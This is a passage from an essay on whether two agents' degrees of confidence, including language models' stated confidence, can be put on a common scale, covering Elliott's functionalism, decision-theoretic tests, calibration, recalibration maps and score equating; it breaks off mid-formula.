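Elliott doubts that comparativists will find another defence of premise 3. He bases this on a survey of when comparisons between quantities of any kind make sense, in which he finds four kinds of case.

| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| One quantity on one scale | Two masses in kilograms |
| One quantity on two scales, with a known conversion | A mass in kilograms and a mass in pounds |
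| Two quantities that reduce to a more basic one | One object's height and another's width, both of them spatial distances |
| Two quantities without units | A refractive index and a relative density |

The refractive index of a substance is the speed of light in a vacuum divided by its speed in that substance. The units cancel, leaving a pure number, about 1.33 for water. Relative density is a substance's density divided by that of a reference material, so water's is 1 if the reference is water. It is odd but correct to say that water's refractive index is greater than its relative density, because no choice of units could make that claim false.

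Elliott argues that, on the comparativist's view, G's confidence and F's confidence fit none of these. He says they are not one quantity, because one quantity gives one ordering and F and G order claims differently. That inference needs more support, since the order of people in a room by mass may change from one year to the next, even though mass is one quantity. But we can also say that someone weighs more this year than another person did last year, and such facts connect the two orderings. Comparativism starts from each agent's own ranking, which includes no such facts. Adding a basic relation such as "G is surer of rain than F is of snow" would solve the problem only by assuming what needed explaining.

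Nor can the comparativist easily reduce the two agents' confidence to something more basic. That would take a measure of confidence as such, one that belongs to no particular agent's ranking, and the point of comparativism was to build confidence out of such rankings. (How often each agent turns out to be right is a common measure, but of the agent's record and not of its belief.)

One can also try to force confidence into the last case by taking the distance of a claim from the bottom of the agent's scale and dividing it by the whole length of the scale:

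$$\frac{p(P) - p(\bot)}{p(\top) - p(\bot)}.$$

Here $\top$ is a tautology and $\bot$ a contradiction. The result has no units, but neither does an object's mass divided by the universe's mass, or its volume divided by the universe's volume. We can compare those two shares, but that doesn't make mass comparable with volume. Similarly, we can't tell how sure either agent is of a claim from its relative position in their rankings.

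Elliott admits that comparisons of confidence could be unlike anything else in the sciences, so the survey isn't a proof. But he thinks a theory that treats them as ordinary would be better.

### Confidence as a ratio of two utility differences

In his own theory, which he calls functionalism, confidence is a quantity without units. Take a gamble that gives the better prize if claim $P$ is true and the worse prize otherwise. Standard decision theory sets the utility of the gamble, a number for how much the agent values it, at

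$$u(\text{gamble}) = p\,u(\text{better}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{worse}),$$

where $p$ is the agent's confidence in $P$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{u(\text{gamble}) - u(\text{worse})}{u(\text{better}) - u(\text{worse})}.$$

So confidence is how far the gamble's value to the agent lies along the scale from the worse prize to the better one. Elliott reads the formula as an account of what it is to be confident to degree $p$.

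Suppose G assigns a utility of 10 to the better prize, 0 to the worse prize and 9 to a gamble on rain. F's utilities for the same three things are 300, 100 and 200. Then

$$p_G = \frac{9-0}{10-0} = 0.9, \qquad p_F = \frac{200-100}{300-100} = 0.5.$$

Utility has no natural unit or zero, so it doesn't matter that F's numbers are all larger. If we rewrite F's utilities by subtracting 100 and dividing by 20, they become 10, 0 and 5, and the ratio is still 0.5. In general, replacing $u$ by $ru + s$ adds $s$ to both terms of each difference and multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $r$, so both $s$ and $r$ cancel. We can therefore compare F's and G's confidence without knowing whether F wants the prize more than G does. This matters because Elliott thinks that comparisons of desire between people are meaningless.

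The formula would be circular if the only way to find an agent's utilities were to know its probabilities already. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, found a way around this in an essay of 1926. Take a coin toss whose outcome G doesn't care about in itself. If G is indifferent between "better prize on heads, worse on tails" and the reverse, then

$$p\,u(\text{better}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{worse}) = p\,u(\text{worse}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{better}),$$

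and since the prizes differ in utility, $p$ must be ½. Any third prize that G values exactly as much as this gamble lies halfway between the other two. Repeating the procedure between the halfway prize and the better one finds the three-quarter point, and so on. The result is an interval scale for utility, which is all that the ratio needs.

Elliott adds that everyday language treats confidence as a ratio. People give an object's length in units, such as ten metres, but they say that someone is 90% sure, and belief has no named unit. This is fairly weak evidence, since people might talk in percentages only because probabilities are the standard way of writing degrees of belief.

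### Other numbers for the same choices

The ratio is only as good as the decision theory behind it. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences which fit a probability function also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, provided that one gives up the usual rule for combining belief and utility. Meacham and Weisberg give an example. Replace each probability $p$ below 1 by

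$$f(p) = \frac{1}{1-p} - 2.$$

Suppose we convert each probability $p$ below 1 to a "belief" $f = p/(1-p) - 1$, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 8, and 0 becomes −1. An agent who weights each prize's utility by $1 - 1/(f+2)$ makes the same choices as an agent who maximises expected utility with probability $p$, because the two weights are equal.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* examines whether such a pair of descriptions attributes different states of mind to the agent or the same state in different notation. A functionalist can say that 0.9 and 8 are two names for the state that makes the agent value a gamble nine-tenths of the way from its worse prize to its better one. On this view, two agents' degrees of belief can be compared as long as both are described in the same notation, just as two weights can be compared when both are in kilograms or both are in pounds.

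But the utilities can change as well, and then the ratio may not stay fixed. Suppose we replace each of G's utilities $u$ with $2^u$. The worse prize, the gamble and the better prize go from 0, 9 and 10 to 1, 512 and 1,024. G's choices still make sense if we take G to value a gamble by raising each prize's value to the power of its probability and multiplying the results: $1{,}024^{0.9} \times 1^{0.1} = 512$. But Elliott's formula now gives G a ratio of $511/1{,}023$, slightly below 0.5. If F's utilities stay as they were, F now counts as marginally surer of rain than G. So the units cancel only if we assume that gambles average the utilities of their prizes, and comparing F with G assumes this for both of them. Similarly, "twice as long" does not keep its meaning on the length scale where joining rods means multiplying.

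### Agents whose choices hide their confidence

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek describe a Zen monk who is indifferent among all things. For the monk, the difference in utility between any two prizes is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Yet the monk presumably has beliefs and is surer of some things than of others.

Elliott replies that a state's functional role includes what it would do in combination with other desires. The monk's confidence in rain is the state that would typically lead someone who did care about the prizes to value the gamble at a certain point between them. This saves the definition, but there may then be a fact about how sure the monk is that no offer we can make will reveal. Meacham and Weisberg raise the same difficulty for a related view, which specifies only what an agent's beliefs would be if its preferences met certain conditions. They object that we have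 no evidence about the cases it covers.

Other agents have preferences that don't reflect their beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes is hit on the head and wakes with the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences among actions stay the same. A theorist who infers his beliefs from his preferences will still attribute his old beliefs to him. They also discuss the philosopher David Christensen's point that belief is connected with fear, anger and memory as well as with choice. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. Elliott can say that a state has its *typical* role even when something interferes with it. That seems right, but a tester then has to know when something is interfering.

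Attitudes to risk interfere all the time. Lara Buchak's theory, in *Risk and Rationality*, gives each agent a risk function $r$, strictly increasing, with $r(0) = 0$ and $r(1) = 1$, and values the gamble at

$$u(\text{gamble}) = u(\text{worse}) + r(p)\,[u(\text{better}) - u(\text{worse})].$$

Elliott's ratio now equals $r(p)$ instead of $p$. Suppose G is cautious, with $r(p) = p^2$, and F is neutral about risk. If G's confidence in a claim is 0.8 and F's is 0.7, G's ratio is 0.64 and F's is 0.70. Anyone who treated the ratios as confidence would wrongly conclude that F is more confident than G.

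Elliott corrects for risk by applying the inverse of the risk function to the ratio. Here the inverse is the square root, so a ratio of 0.64 gives a degree of belief of 0.8. This requires knowing G's attitude to risk independently, which Ramsey's coin helps to establish. If G doesn't mind which side wins the better prize, heads has probability ½ for G. If G then values the gamble only a quarter of the way from the worse prize to the better one, $r(½) = ¼$. With enough events of known probability, one can work out the rest of the risk function. Risk therefore makes confidence harder to measure, but not impossible in principle.

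State-dependent utility is a more serious problem, which Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane analysed in 1990. Suppose that G gives rain a probability of ½ and that a taxi voucher has a utility of 2 for G in the rain and 1 on a dry day, while having no voucher has a utility of 0 either way. Someone who doesn't know this might assume that the voucher has a constant utility of 1.5 and that G gives rain a probability of ⅔. Both descriptions imply the same choice between any two bets with the voucher as the prize.

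| | Voucher whatever happens | Voucher if it rains | Voucher if it is dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain ½, voucher worth 2 or 1 | $½ \times 2 + ½ \times 1 = 1.5$ | $½ \times 2 = 1$ | $½ \times 1 = 0.5$ |
| Probability of rain ⅔, voucher always worth 1.5 | $1.5$ | $⅔ \times 1.5 = 1$ | $⅓ \times 1.5 = 0.5$ |

The trick works in general because expected utility is a sum of products, each multiplying the probability of a state of the world by the utility in that state. If we multiply a state's probability by some positive weight and divide the utilities in that state by the same weight, the products stay the same. We can then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1 again. So with suitable weights, any probability of rain between 0 and 1 would fit G's choices.

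Elliott's ratio for G is $1/1.5$, or about 0.67. If F's probability for rain is 0.6, and F values the voucher equally in any weather, the ratio for F is 0.6. The ratios therefore make G seem surer of rain than F, although G is less sure.

Elliott guards against this in a footnote by assuming that the agent is indifferent between having the better prize and having it in a world where $P$ is true, and likewise for the worse prize when $P$ is false. The voucher breaks that assumption. We would need a prize whose value doesn't depend on the weather, and even cash may not qualify, because G could spend it on a taxi. Bets alone can't show which prizes qualify, because the same bets fit both the first and second rows of the table. We could ask G whether a voucher is better on a wet day, but we would then be relying on what G says rather than what G chooses, because we can't offer G a choice of weather.

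I think functionalism still explains better than comparativism what it *means* for one agent to be surer than another. It also shows that we can infer this from their behaviour only if one decision theory fits both agents, the tester corrects for caution, and the prizes are worth the same whether or not the claim is true.

### What the account requires of a language model

Whether a model's written "90%" can be placed on a common scale depends on what a degree of belief is. Elliott notes in his book that some people understand degrees of belief as explicit judgements of probability, made on the spot. Others, himself included, understand them as implicit attitudes, which can guide behaviour even when introspection doesn't reveal them. On his account, two models that both write 90% are equally confident only if the state behind each number would also lead the model, in its choices, to value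 a gamble on the claim nine-tenths of the way from the worse prize to the better one.

A points scheme with an option to abstain would test this. The model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses $k$ points for a wrong one, and gets 0 if it abstains. A model that maximises expected points is indifferent when $p - k(1-p) = 0$, which gives

$$p = \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

This is Elliott's ratio again, with $-k$ as the worse prize, 1 as the better prize and 0 as the value of the gamble. By raising the penalty until the model stops answering, a tester finds the confidence on which it acts. Here are two imaginary models that both state a confidence of 0.8 in the same answer:

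| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Answers | Answers |
| 3 | 0.75 | Answers | Abstains |
| 9 | 0.90 | Abstains | Abstains |

Models A and B both report a confidence of 0.8. A's choices are consistent with a confidence between 0.75 and 0.90, which agrees with its report, but B's are consistent with one between 0.50 and 0.75. If both models act to earn points, A is more confident than B.

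Requests for help allow a similar test. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and the model can pass the question to an expert who is always right, for a deduction of 0.3 points. Passing the question on then earns 0.7 points, so the model should do so whenever its confidence in its own answer is below 0.7. Because there is some randomness in a model's responses, the tester would have to repeat each offer and find the deduction at which the model accepts help about half the time.

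If a model states its confidence and makes its choice in the same conversation, it can use the stated number to make the choice. For example, if it has just written "0.6", it can compare that number with the threshold and abstain. Agreement between separate conversations is therefore better evidence that the stated number and the choice have a common source. Kim and Kang found that the stated number can also change depending on whether the same answer is presented as the model's own or as the user's. If the model's choices stay the same in both versions, at most one of the two numbers can match them.

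The difficulties with human agents also arise with models. A model may have no stake in the points, like the monk, and treat the scheme as just another instruction. The ratio would then describe how the model behaves under that instruction. A model might also be cautious, which a tester could check by offering it gambles with known chances under the same scheme. If it turns down a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 1 point and a 20% chance of losing 3, which is worth 0.2 points on average, its abstentions on real questions may reflect caution as much as doubt.

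State-dependent utility is a particular worry for own-answer confidence, where a model bets that its own answer is correct, because training may have made correct answers valuable to the model apart from any points. Suppose that being right is worth an extra point to model B, on top of the 1 point in the scheme. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, B will answer whenever $2p - 3(1-p)$ is above 0, that is, at any confidence above 0.6. A model whose utility depends only on points needs 0.75. Having both models bet on a shared claim that neither has proposed would remove this extra incentive and ensure that they bet on the same event.

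## Calibration as a common scale

Calibration gives a common scale more directly than inferring confidence from choices, because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agents. If 80% of the claims that A scores at 0.8 are true, and the same holds for B, then 0.8 stands for the same frequency in both, and frequencies are on an absolute scale.

Some models come close to this without any correction. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found that base models (language models before their training as chat assistants) are remarkably well calibrated on open-ended questions when testers measure confidence from repeated samples.

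### What a shared number means

The forecasters F and G are both calibrated, but F gives a probability of 0.5 to all 100 claims, while G gives 0.9 to 50 of them. Both numbers are correct as frequencies, because half of the 100 claims are true, and so are 90% of the 50 that G picked out. Two calibrated forecasters can therefore give different probabilities to the same claim.

Two agents can give the same probability based on different evidence. Suppose two calibrated agents, A and B, each give 0.8 to the claim that a certain drug lowers blood pressure, which would have a probability of 0.5 without any evidence. If A and B have read the same trial, someone who hears from both should also give the claim 0.8. If they have read two independent trials, each trial favours the claim by 4 to 1, so the two together favour it by 16 to 1, and the listener should give it about 0.94.

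Comparing A's and B's confidence also requires measuring their calibration on the same kind of questions and with the same standard for a correct answer. If A is calibrated on trivia and B on mathematics, each is right 80% of the time when it gives 0.8 in its own subject, but we can't infer from this how often A is right when it gives 0.8 on a mathematics question. And if A's tester accepts "about 300" for 299 while B's tester requires the exact figure, "correct" means something different for each.

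Even with one set of questions and one grading rule, an average can hide differences between subjects. Suppose half of the answers that A scores at 0.8 are about history and half about chemistry, and A gets 95% of the history answers right but only 65% of the chemistry answers, for an average of 80%. If B's answers at 0.8 are right 80% of the time in both subjects, B's 0.8 deserves more trust than A's on a chemistry question and less on a history question.

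### Dawid's test sets

The statistician A. P. Dawid gave this problem a general form. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day for the next. Pick out a test set of days, then compare the share on which it rained with the average forecast for those days. The usual calibration curve uses one kind of test set, the days on which the forecast was close to a given value such as 30%. Dawid allows any rule for picking days that relies only on what the forecaster could know the day before. (A rule that relied on the next day's weather could pick only the dry days and make any forecaster look bad.)

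Suppose it rains on 30% of days, but in spells, so that 60% of rainy days are followed by another. A forecaster who says 30% every day has a perfect calibration curve. On days after rain, however, the forecast is still 30% but it rains 60% of the time. Recalibration wouldn't help, because 30% is already right overall. Dawid warns that a satisfactory curve, even one achieved by recalibration, gives no assurance about other test sets.

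Requiring calibration on a wide range of test sets brings agents' scores much closer together. *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) shows that any two sequences of forecasts that meet its criterion must agree in the long run. For example, on the 50 claims that G scores at 0.9, F's average score is 0.5 but 90% of the claims are true, so F fails on that test set. If F had access to G's scores, it could pass only by moving to 0.9 on those claims. But the agreed values depend on how much information the forecasts take into account, so without G's scores F may stay at 0.5. The theorem also concerns infinite sequences, so it doesn't guarantee agreement on a finite benchmark such as *Humanity's Last Exam*, which has 2,500 questions.

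Dawid's forecaster finds out every day whether it rained, but a model taking a benchmark usually gets no such feedback. Without it, even sensible probabilities can fail a calibration test. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that without feedback, coherent assessors expect to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events if and only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose a model thinks a quiz is equally likely to be straightforward, where it will get 90% right, or full of trick questions, where it will get 50% right. It can then reasonably give each answer a 0.7 probability of being correct. But its accuracy will be near 90% or near 50%, so its confidence will be off by about 20 points either way.

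### The reference-class problem

Every claim belongs to many possible test sets, and the frequency of true claims may differ between them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called the question of which frequency to use the problem of the reference class.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges a common view of risk scores, such as those that predict whether someone will commit a crime. Many writers hold that if such scores are calibrated among Black people and among white people, a given score "means the same thing" for both. Hu imagines Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8, which corresponds to an 80% risk. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women, and 70% of 20-year-old white women. The scores are calibrated by race and by age, but that doesn't settle which of these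 figures is Emily's risk.

One remedy is multicalibration, which Noarov and Roth (2023) describe as calibration within every group in a chosen collection as well as overall. Hu argues that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group, since for any other predictor there is a group made up of just the cases it gets wrong. In *Beyond Calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) say that a classifier has "grouping loss" when it gives the same score to cases with different true probabilities, which can happen even if it is perfectly calibrated and as accurate as possible. F has grouping loss on all 100 claims, which G can sort into likely and unlikely ones.

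*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) argues that the reference-class problem isn't really a problem, because people can choose the groups that matter for their decisions. Höltgen calls a set of predictions calibrated if they add up to the number of events that occur. In one example, getting caught in the rain without an umbrella is a loss of 3, and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1. Taking the umbrella has the lower expected loss if the chance of rain, $p$, satisfies $3p > 1 - p$, which means it is above 25%. To predict the total loss from this policy, the forecasts only need to be calibrated on the days with forecasts above 25% and on the days with forecasts below it, so nobody needs to know a "true" chance of rain for any particular day.

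Hu is concerned with what a score means for one person, and Höltgen with how well a policy does over many cases. Höltgen's answer seems good enough for a program that puts thousands of questions to two models. It is much weaker for a patient deciding on a single treatment, and Höltgen accepts that calibration can't be expected on a few grave decisions. *The calibration question* (1984) goes further, objecting that long-run frequency is irrelevant to judging the probability of any one event, and treats calibration as a property of an agent's whole body of opinion.

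To calculate a calibration score, testers must choose how to group cases, even if they don't mention the choice. Höltgen and Williamson (2023), in *On the Richness of Calibration*, list the decisions involved: what makes two cases similar, how large the groups are, what structure they have, and how to combine the groups' errors into one score. ECE groups cases by their predictions. Höltgen and Williamson trace this partly to weather forecasting, where evaluators saw the forecasts and outcomes but not the information behind them. Forecasters also used a few round values, such as multiples of 10%, so grouping by forecast seemed natural. Testers could instead group cases by topic or another feature of the question, and Höltgen and Williamson think there is no "correct" way to group them.

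Grouping predictions by topic alone can hide total failure. Höltgen and Williamson imagine groups in which half the cases are positive, and a predictor that assigns 0 to every positive case and 1 to every negative one. The average prediction in each group is 0.5, which matches the share of positives, even though every prediction is as wrong as possible. So to check whether a score of 0.8 means the same thing from two agents on chemistry questions, a tester has to group predictions by both topic and score.

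Checking calibration within groups takes a lot of data. By Höltgen's formula, if an agent's scores in some group are 20 points too high on average, up to about 10% of random samples of 200 cases would show a gap below 5 points. With samples of 500, that limit falls to 0.4%. But collecting 500 cases for each combination of 20 topics and ten confidence levels would require 100,000 graded answers per agent.

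### Recalibration maps

Most agents' raw scores are not calibrated, but testers with enough graded answers can correct them. Dawid mentions a suggestion, made by the statistician David Cox among others, that if it rains on 20% of the days for which a forecaster says 30%, people should read that forecaster's 30% as 20%. A recalibration map makes this correction for every score, and with a separate map for each agent, testers can translate one agent's scores into another's. Here are the records of two imaginary models on the same questions.

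| Raw score | A's correct answers | A's map | B's correct answers | B's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | (never used) | | 70 of 100 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 52 of 100 | 0.50 | 80 of 100 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 48 of 100 | 0.50 | 90 of 100 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 96 of 100 | 0.96 |

Suppose model A's answers are correct 70% of the time when it reports 0.9 confidence, and model B's are correct 70% of the time when it reports 0.6. A's 0.9 is then equivalent to B's 0.6. If A gives its answer 0.9 and B gives a different answer 0.7, A's raw score is higher, but the calibration maps convert the scores to 0.70 and 0.80, so B's answer is more likely to be correct.

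These maps come from isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing map with the smallest squared error. A was right slightly less often at 0.8 than at 0.7, so the method merges the two levels and gives both $100/200 = 0.50$.

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with only two parameters, so it needs less data but goes wrong if the curve has the wrong shape. It turns a raw score $c$ into a new score $c'$ by changing the odds:

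$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = k\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The tester chooses $k$ and $\alpha$ to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. For example, $k = 1$ and $\alpha = ½$ reduce the odds for a score of 0.9 from 9 to 3, which changes the score to 0.75. Temperature scaling is a simpler method that divides a model's raw values for all options by a single temperature $T$. With two options, this is the same as setting $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/T$.

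Applying two Platt maps in sequence is equivalent to applying a single Platt map. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which fits the two Platt parameters separately for each of several scorers, notes that such a combination cannot pick up any new feature of the question or the answer. The same limit applies to any map that uses only the raw score. For example, if a model gives two answers a score of 0.9, their scores will still be equal after mapping.

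Calibration maps can be very different for different real models. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) fits temperatures of 8.7 in English and 10.9 in Arabic for a Qwen model, but 3.4 and 5.7 for Jais. At a temperature of 10.9, odds of 99 to 1 between two options shrink to about 1.5 to 1. Temperature scaling cut ECE by 82% to 93%, to between 0.035 and 0.068. But 98% of Jais's scores on the Arabic test ended up in two bins around 0.27 to 0.35, close to the accuracy of guessing. Jais's scaled scores roughly match how often it is right, but they hardly help identify which Arabic questions it gets right.

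### Score equating in educational testing

Exam boards face a similar problem when two versions of a test contain different questions and one is harder. They use equating to convert scores on one version into scores on the other. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026) distinguishes equating from scaling, which establishes the scale for reporting scores. When recalibration is compared to equating, the two agents correspond to the two tests and the claims to the examinees.

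Recalibration maps use correctness labels to put two models' confidence in their own answers on a common scale. Percentile matching, one way to equate two versions of a test, doesn't require knowing the examinees' true ability. It treats the score exceeded by 30% of examinees on one version as equal to the score exceeded by 30% on the other. Using it for the models' confidence would be a mistake, because a model that is right 90% of the time would get the same spread of scores as one that is right 40% of the time.

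Testing specialists commonly list five requirements for equating. Recalibrated confidence scores meet some of them only in part.

| Requirement | Two recalibrated agents |
|---|---|
| Both tests measure the same thing | Met for a shared claim, but not for own-answer confidence when the answers differ |
| Both tests are equally reliable | Often not met: F's scores don't separate true claims from false ones at all, while G's do so quite well |
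| Converting a score to the other test and back returns the same score | Not met where a map merges scores, as with A's 0.7 and 0.8 |
| It makes no difference to examinees which test they take | Met only for users who know nothing about the claim except its score |
| The conversion is the same in every population | Depends on the questions |

The fourth requirement is an ideal even for exams. *A Matter of Indifference* (2019), from the US educational assessment centre NCIEA, calls it a tenet rather than a requirement.

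Population invariance is the hardest requirement for confidence scores to meet. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, treat it as part of the definition of equating and propose measures of how much a conversion differs between subgroups. Exams don't always meet it either. In 1988 Linda Cook and colleagues found that the conversion for a biology exam differed between students who sat it in December, most of whom had taken no biology recently, and students who sat it in June, most of whom had just finished a course. A licensing-exam study summarised in *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), a list from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, found nearly the same conversion for first-time candidates and repeaters. When the researchers divided the repeaters by which version they had taken before, the conversions differed substantially.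 The reference-class problem therefore applies to grouping people as well as claims.

A recalibration map can change between sets of questions just because one set is harder. Suppose model A assigns 0.9 confidence to 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, on easy and hard questions alike. On an easy set, where A gets 50 of 100 questions right, it assigns 0.9 to 30 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so 0.9 should map to $30/45 \approx 0.67$. On a hard set, where A gets 20 of 100 right, it assigns 0.9 to 12 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 0.9 should map to $12/36 \approx 0.33$. A's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on both sets, but a map fitted on the easy set would double the correct value for these answers on the hard set.

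### Whether maps carry over between tasks

The most direct recent evidence comes from Imam (2026), in *Zuse*, who tested models that choose among given options instead of writing text. The largest model had an ECE of 0.016 over the whole European test suite. When ECE was computed separately for each of the 11 sources and then averaged, weighted by source size, it was more than twice as high, at 0.035. The figure for the whole suite was lower because overconfidence on some sources cancelled out underconfidence on others. All three models tested were overconfident on general-knowledge questions and underconfident on judgements of grammar.

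One temperature cannot correct the errors on both knowledge and grammar, which go in opposite directions at all three model sizes. Imam's fitted temperature reduced the error on only 7 of the 11 sources, and the best temperatures for individual sources ranged from about 0.25 to 2.5. With two options, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.84 at the lowest temperature and 0.54 at the highest. The results are Imam's own, from models trained once each and selected using this same suite. That selection might have lowered the overall ECE, but it doesn't obviously explain why the two errors go in opposite directions.

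The language of the questions seemed to matter much less. On equivalent reading and topic questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy in Imam's models varied across 26 languages about as much as expected by chance. In the medical study, temperatures were higher for Arabic than for English, but the Arabic and English questions came from different benchmarks, so the difference may come from the questions rather than the language.

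Other work found similar differences between tasks in chat models. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.483 for GPT-5.4 on logic problems when the model stated its confidence before solving them, and much lower errors for trivia. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error on logic rose from 0.341 for confidence stated before solving to 0.472 for confidence stated afterwards, so even one model on one task may need a separate map for each. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) finds the same pattern in token probabilities, with much higher ECE on mathematical and hard science questions than on factual ones. It also finds that many chat models put nearly all their probability on one option, so their confidence varies too little for a map to be much use.

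Difficulty can have this effect within a single task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions at four levels of difficulty and found that they became more overconfident as the questions got harder and tended to be underconfident on the easier ones. A single map fitted to all four levels would therefore tend to leave scores too high on the hardest questions and too low on the easiest.

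Training can also build a calibration map into the model. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often GPT-4.1-mini repeated each answer, converted that share into the accuracy they had observed at that level of repetition, and trained the model to state the result. They trained it on three question sets and tested it on new questions from those sets and on three sets not used in training.

| Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
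|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic multiple choice (trained) | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| School mathematics (trained) | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Trivia (trained) | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law (new) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The training helped far less on the new sets. On common misconceptions, the model got better at ranking its answers, but its ECE rose by an amount that was not statistically significant. This suggests that a model can carry over some ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones to new tasks, while how often it is right when it states 0.8 confidence still varies by task.

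*Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, sorts tasks into two incompatible families, one for reasoning and the other for retrieving or copying information. Training a model's stated confidence on some tasks in a family carried over to other tasks in the same family. Training on retrieval did not carry over to reasoning, and training across the two families worsened both calibration and accuracy. The remedy was to split confidence into uncertainty about the reasoning and uncertainty about where the evidence is.

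This finding is about retraining, whereas a recalibration map doesn't change the answers, so it cannot lower their accuracy. But if confidence means something different in the two families, a map fitted on retrieval will probably also be wrong for reasoning. Together, this finding and Imam's results are a strong reason to fit each agent's map on the task where people will use it.

### Choosing the more confident answer

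A program that compares two models' answers and keeps the one with higher confidence will keep too many from a model that is consistently overconfident, as A was in the table of raw scores. Recalibrating each model before the comparison should help.

Calibrating two models perfectly doesn't guarantee a good choice between them. Suppose half the questions are history and half are chemistry. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and is right on 95% of the history questions and 65% of the chemistry questions. Model B gives its history answers 0.9 and is right on 90% of them, and gives its chemistry answers 0.6 and is right on 60% of them. Both models are calibrated, so recalibrating each one separately would leave all the scores unchanged.

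| | A's score | A's accuracy | B's score | B's accuracy | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.8 | 95% | 0.9 | 90% | B's |
| Chemistry | 0.8 | 65% | 0.6 | 60% | A's |

The answers the program keeps are right 77.5% of the time, while using model A for everything would give 80%. The kept answers have an average confidence score of 0.85, so they are overconfident even though both models are calibrated.

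Höltgen proves that if several prediction methods are each calibrated, the pool of all their predictions is also calibrated, and most large subsets of the pool are at least approximately calibrated. The kept answers are an exception because the program picks them by their scores, and in this example it picks A's answers only in the subject where A's score of 0.8 is too high.

The program needs calibration among questions that have the same *pair* of scores. When A gives 0.8 and B gives 0.9, a map that uses both scores would convert them to 0.95 and 0.90, the frequencies with which A and B are right on such questions. It would convert 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.65 and 0.60. The program would then keep A's answer in both cases. In general, if the mapped scores match the frequencies for every pair of raw scores, keeping the answer with the higher mapped score gives the best accuracy that the two scores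 allow. Such a map needs more data than two separate maps, one per model, since ten levels for each model make 100 pairs.

Even a good calibration map can use only the information in the confidence scores. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tests whether a model's confidence reflects what that particular model knows, beyond how hard a question is for models in general. It found no sign of this on factual and retrieval tasks, because the models largely agreed on which questions were hard. In mathematics, confidence seemed to help predict which model would succeed, even between models of equal accuracy. But models trained for reasoning were solving the problems while they worked out their confidence, and the effect was not statistically significant between pairs of these models.

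*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models' reports about themselves predict their performance better on factual questions than on reasoning. This is compatible with the finding above. If the same questions are hard for all models, each model's confidence can predict which questions it will get right without helping anyone decide which of two models to believe on a given question. For reasoning tasks, *Beyond Confidence* found that a model's report of how much effort a question takes predicted its performance more reliably than its confidence did.

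None of these experiments recalibrated two models and then chose between their answers. A direct test would fit the recalibration maps on one set of graded answers from a task, choose between the models' answers on new questions from the same task, and compare the results with always using the more accurate model. The test needs new questions because a fit can perform worse on data that wasn't used to make it. On an English test suite, Imam set a confidence threshold that kept the error rate at 5% on one half of the data, but the same threshold gave an error rate of 8.9% on the other half.

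## How the way of asking changes the confidence score

A recalibration map can fail when the tester changes the prompt, even if the questions stay the same. Suppose model A's stated confidence in a set of answers is 0.9 under one wording and 0.7 under another. A map fitted under the first wording will adjust every 0.7 incorrectly. If the new wording doesn't change model B's scores, the comparison between A and B also changes, although neither model's knowledge has changed.

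Psychologists have the same worry when they give one questionnaire to several groups of people. They look for measurement invariance, which means that people in the same underlying state give the same distribution of responses, whichever group they belong to.

### Measurement invariance

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) states the condition as

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w) \quad \text{for all } x, w, v.$$

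Here $w$ is the underlying state, $v$ is the group, and $F$ gives the probability of a response of $x$ or lower. Once you know a respondent's state, also knowing their group doesn't help you predict their response. If the groups are two language models and the state is confidence in a claim, the models must be equally likely to write 0.9, or any other number, when they are equally confident.

Psychologists usually test this in stages, with a linear model of the response. For a confidence score $c$ from model $m$, it would be

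$$c = \alpha_m + \lambda_m s + \varepsilon,$$

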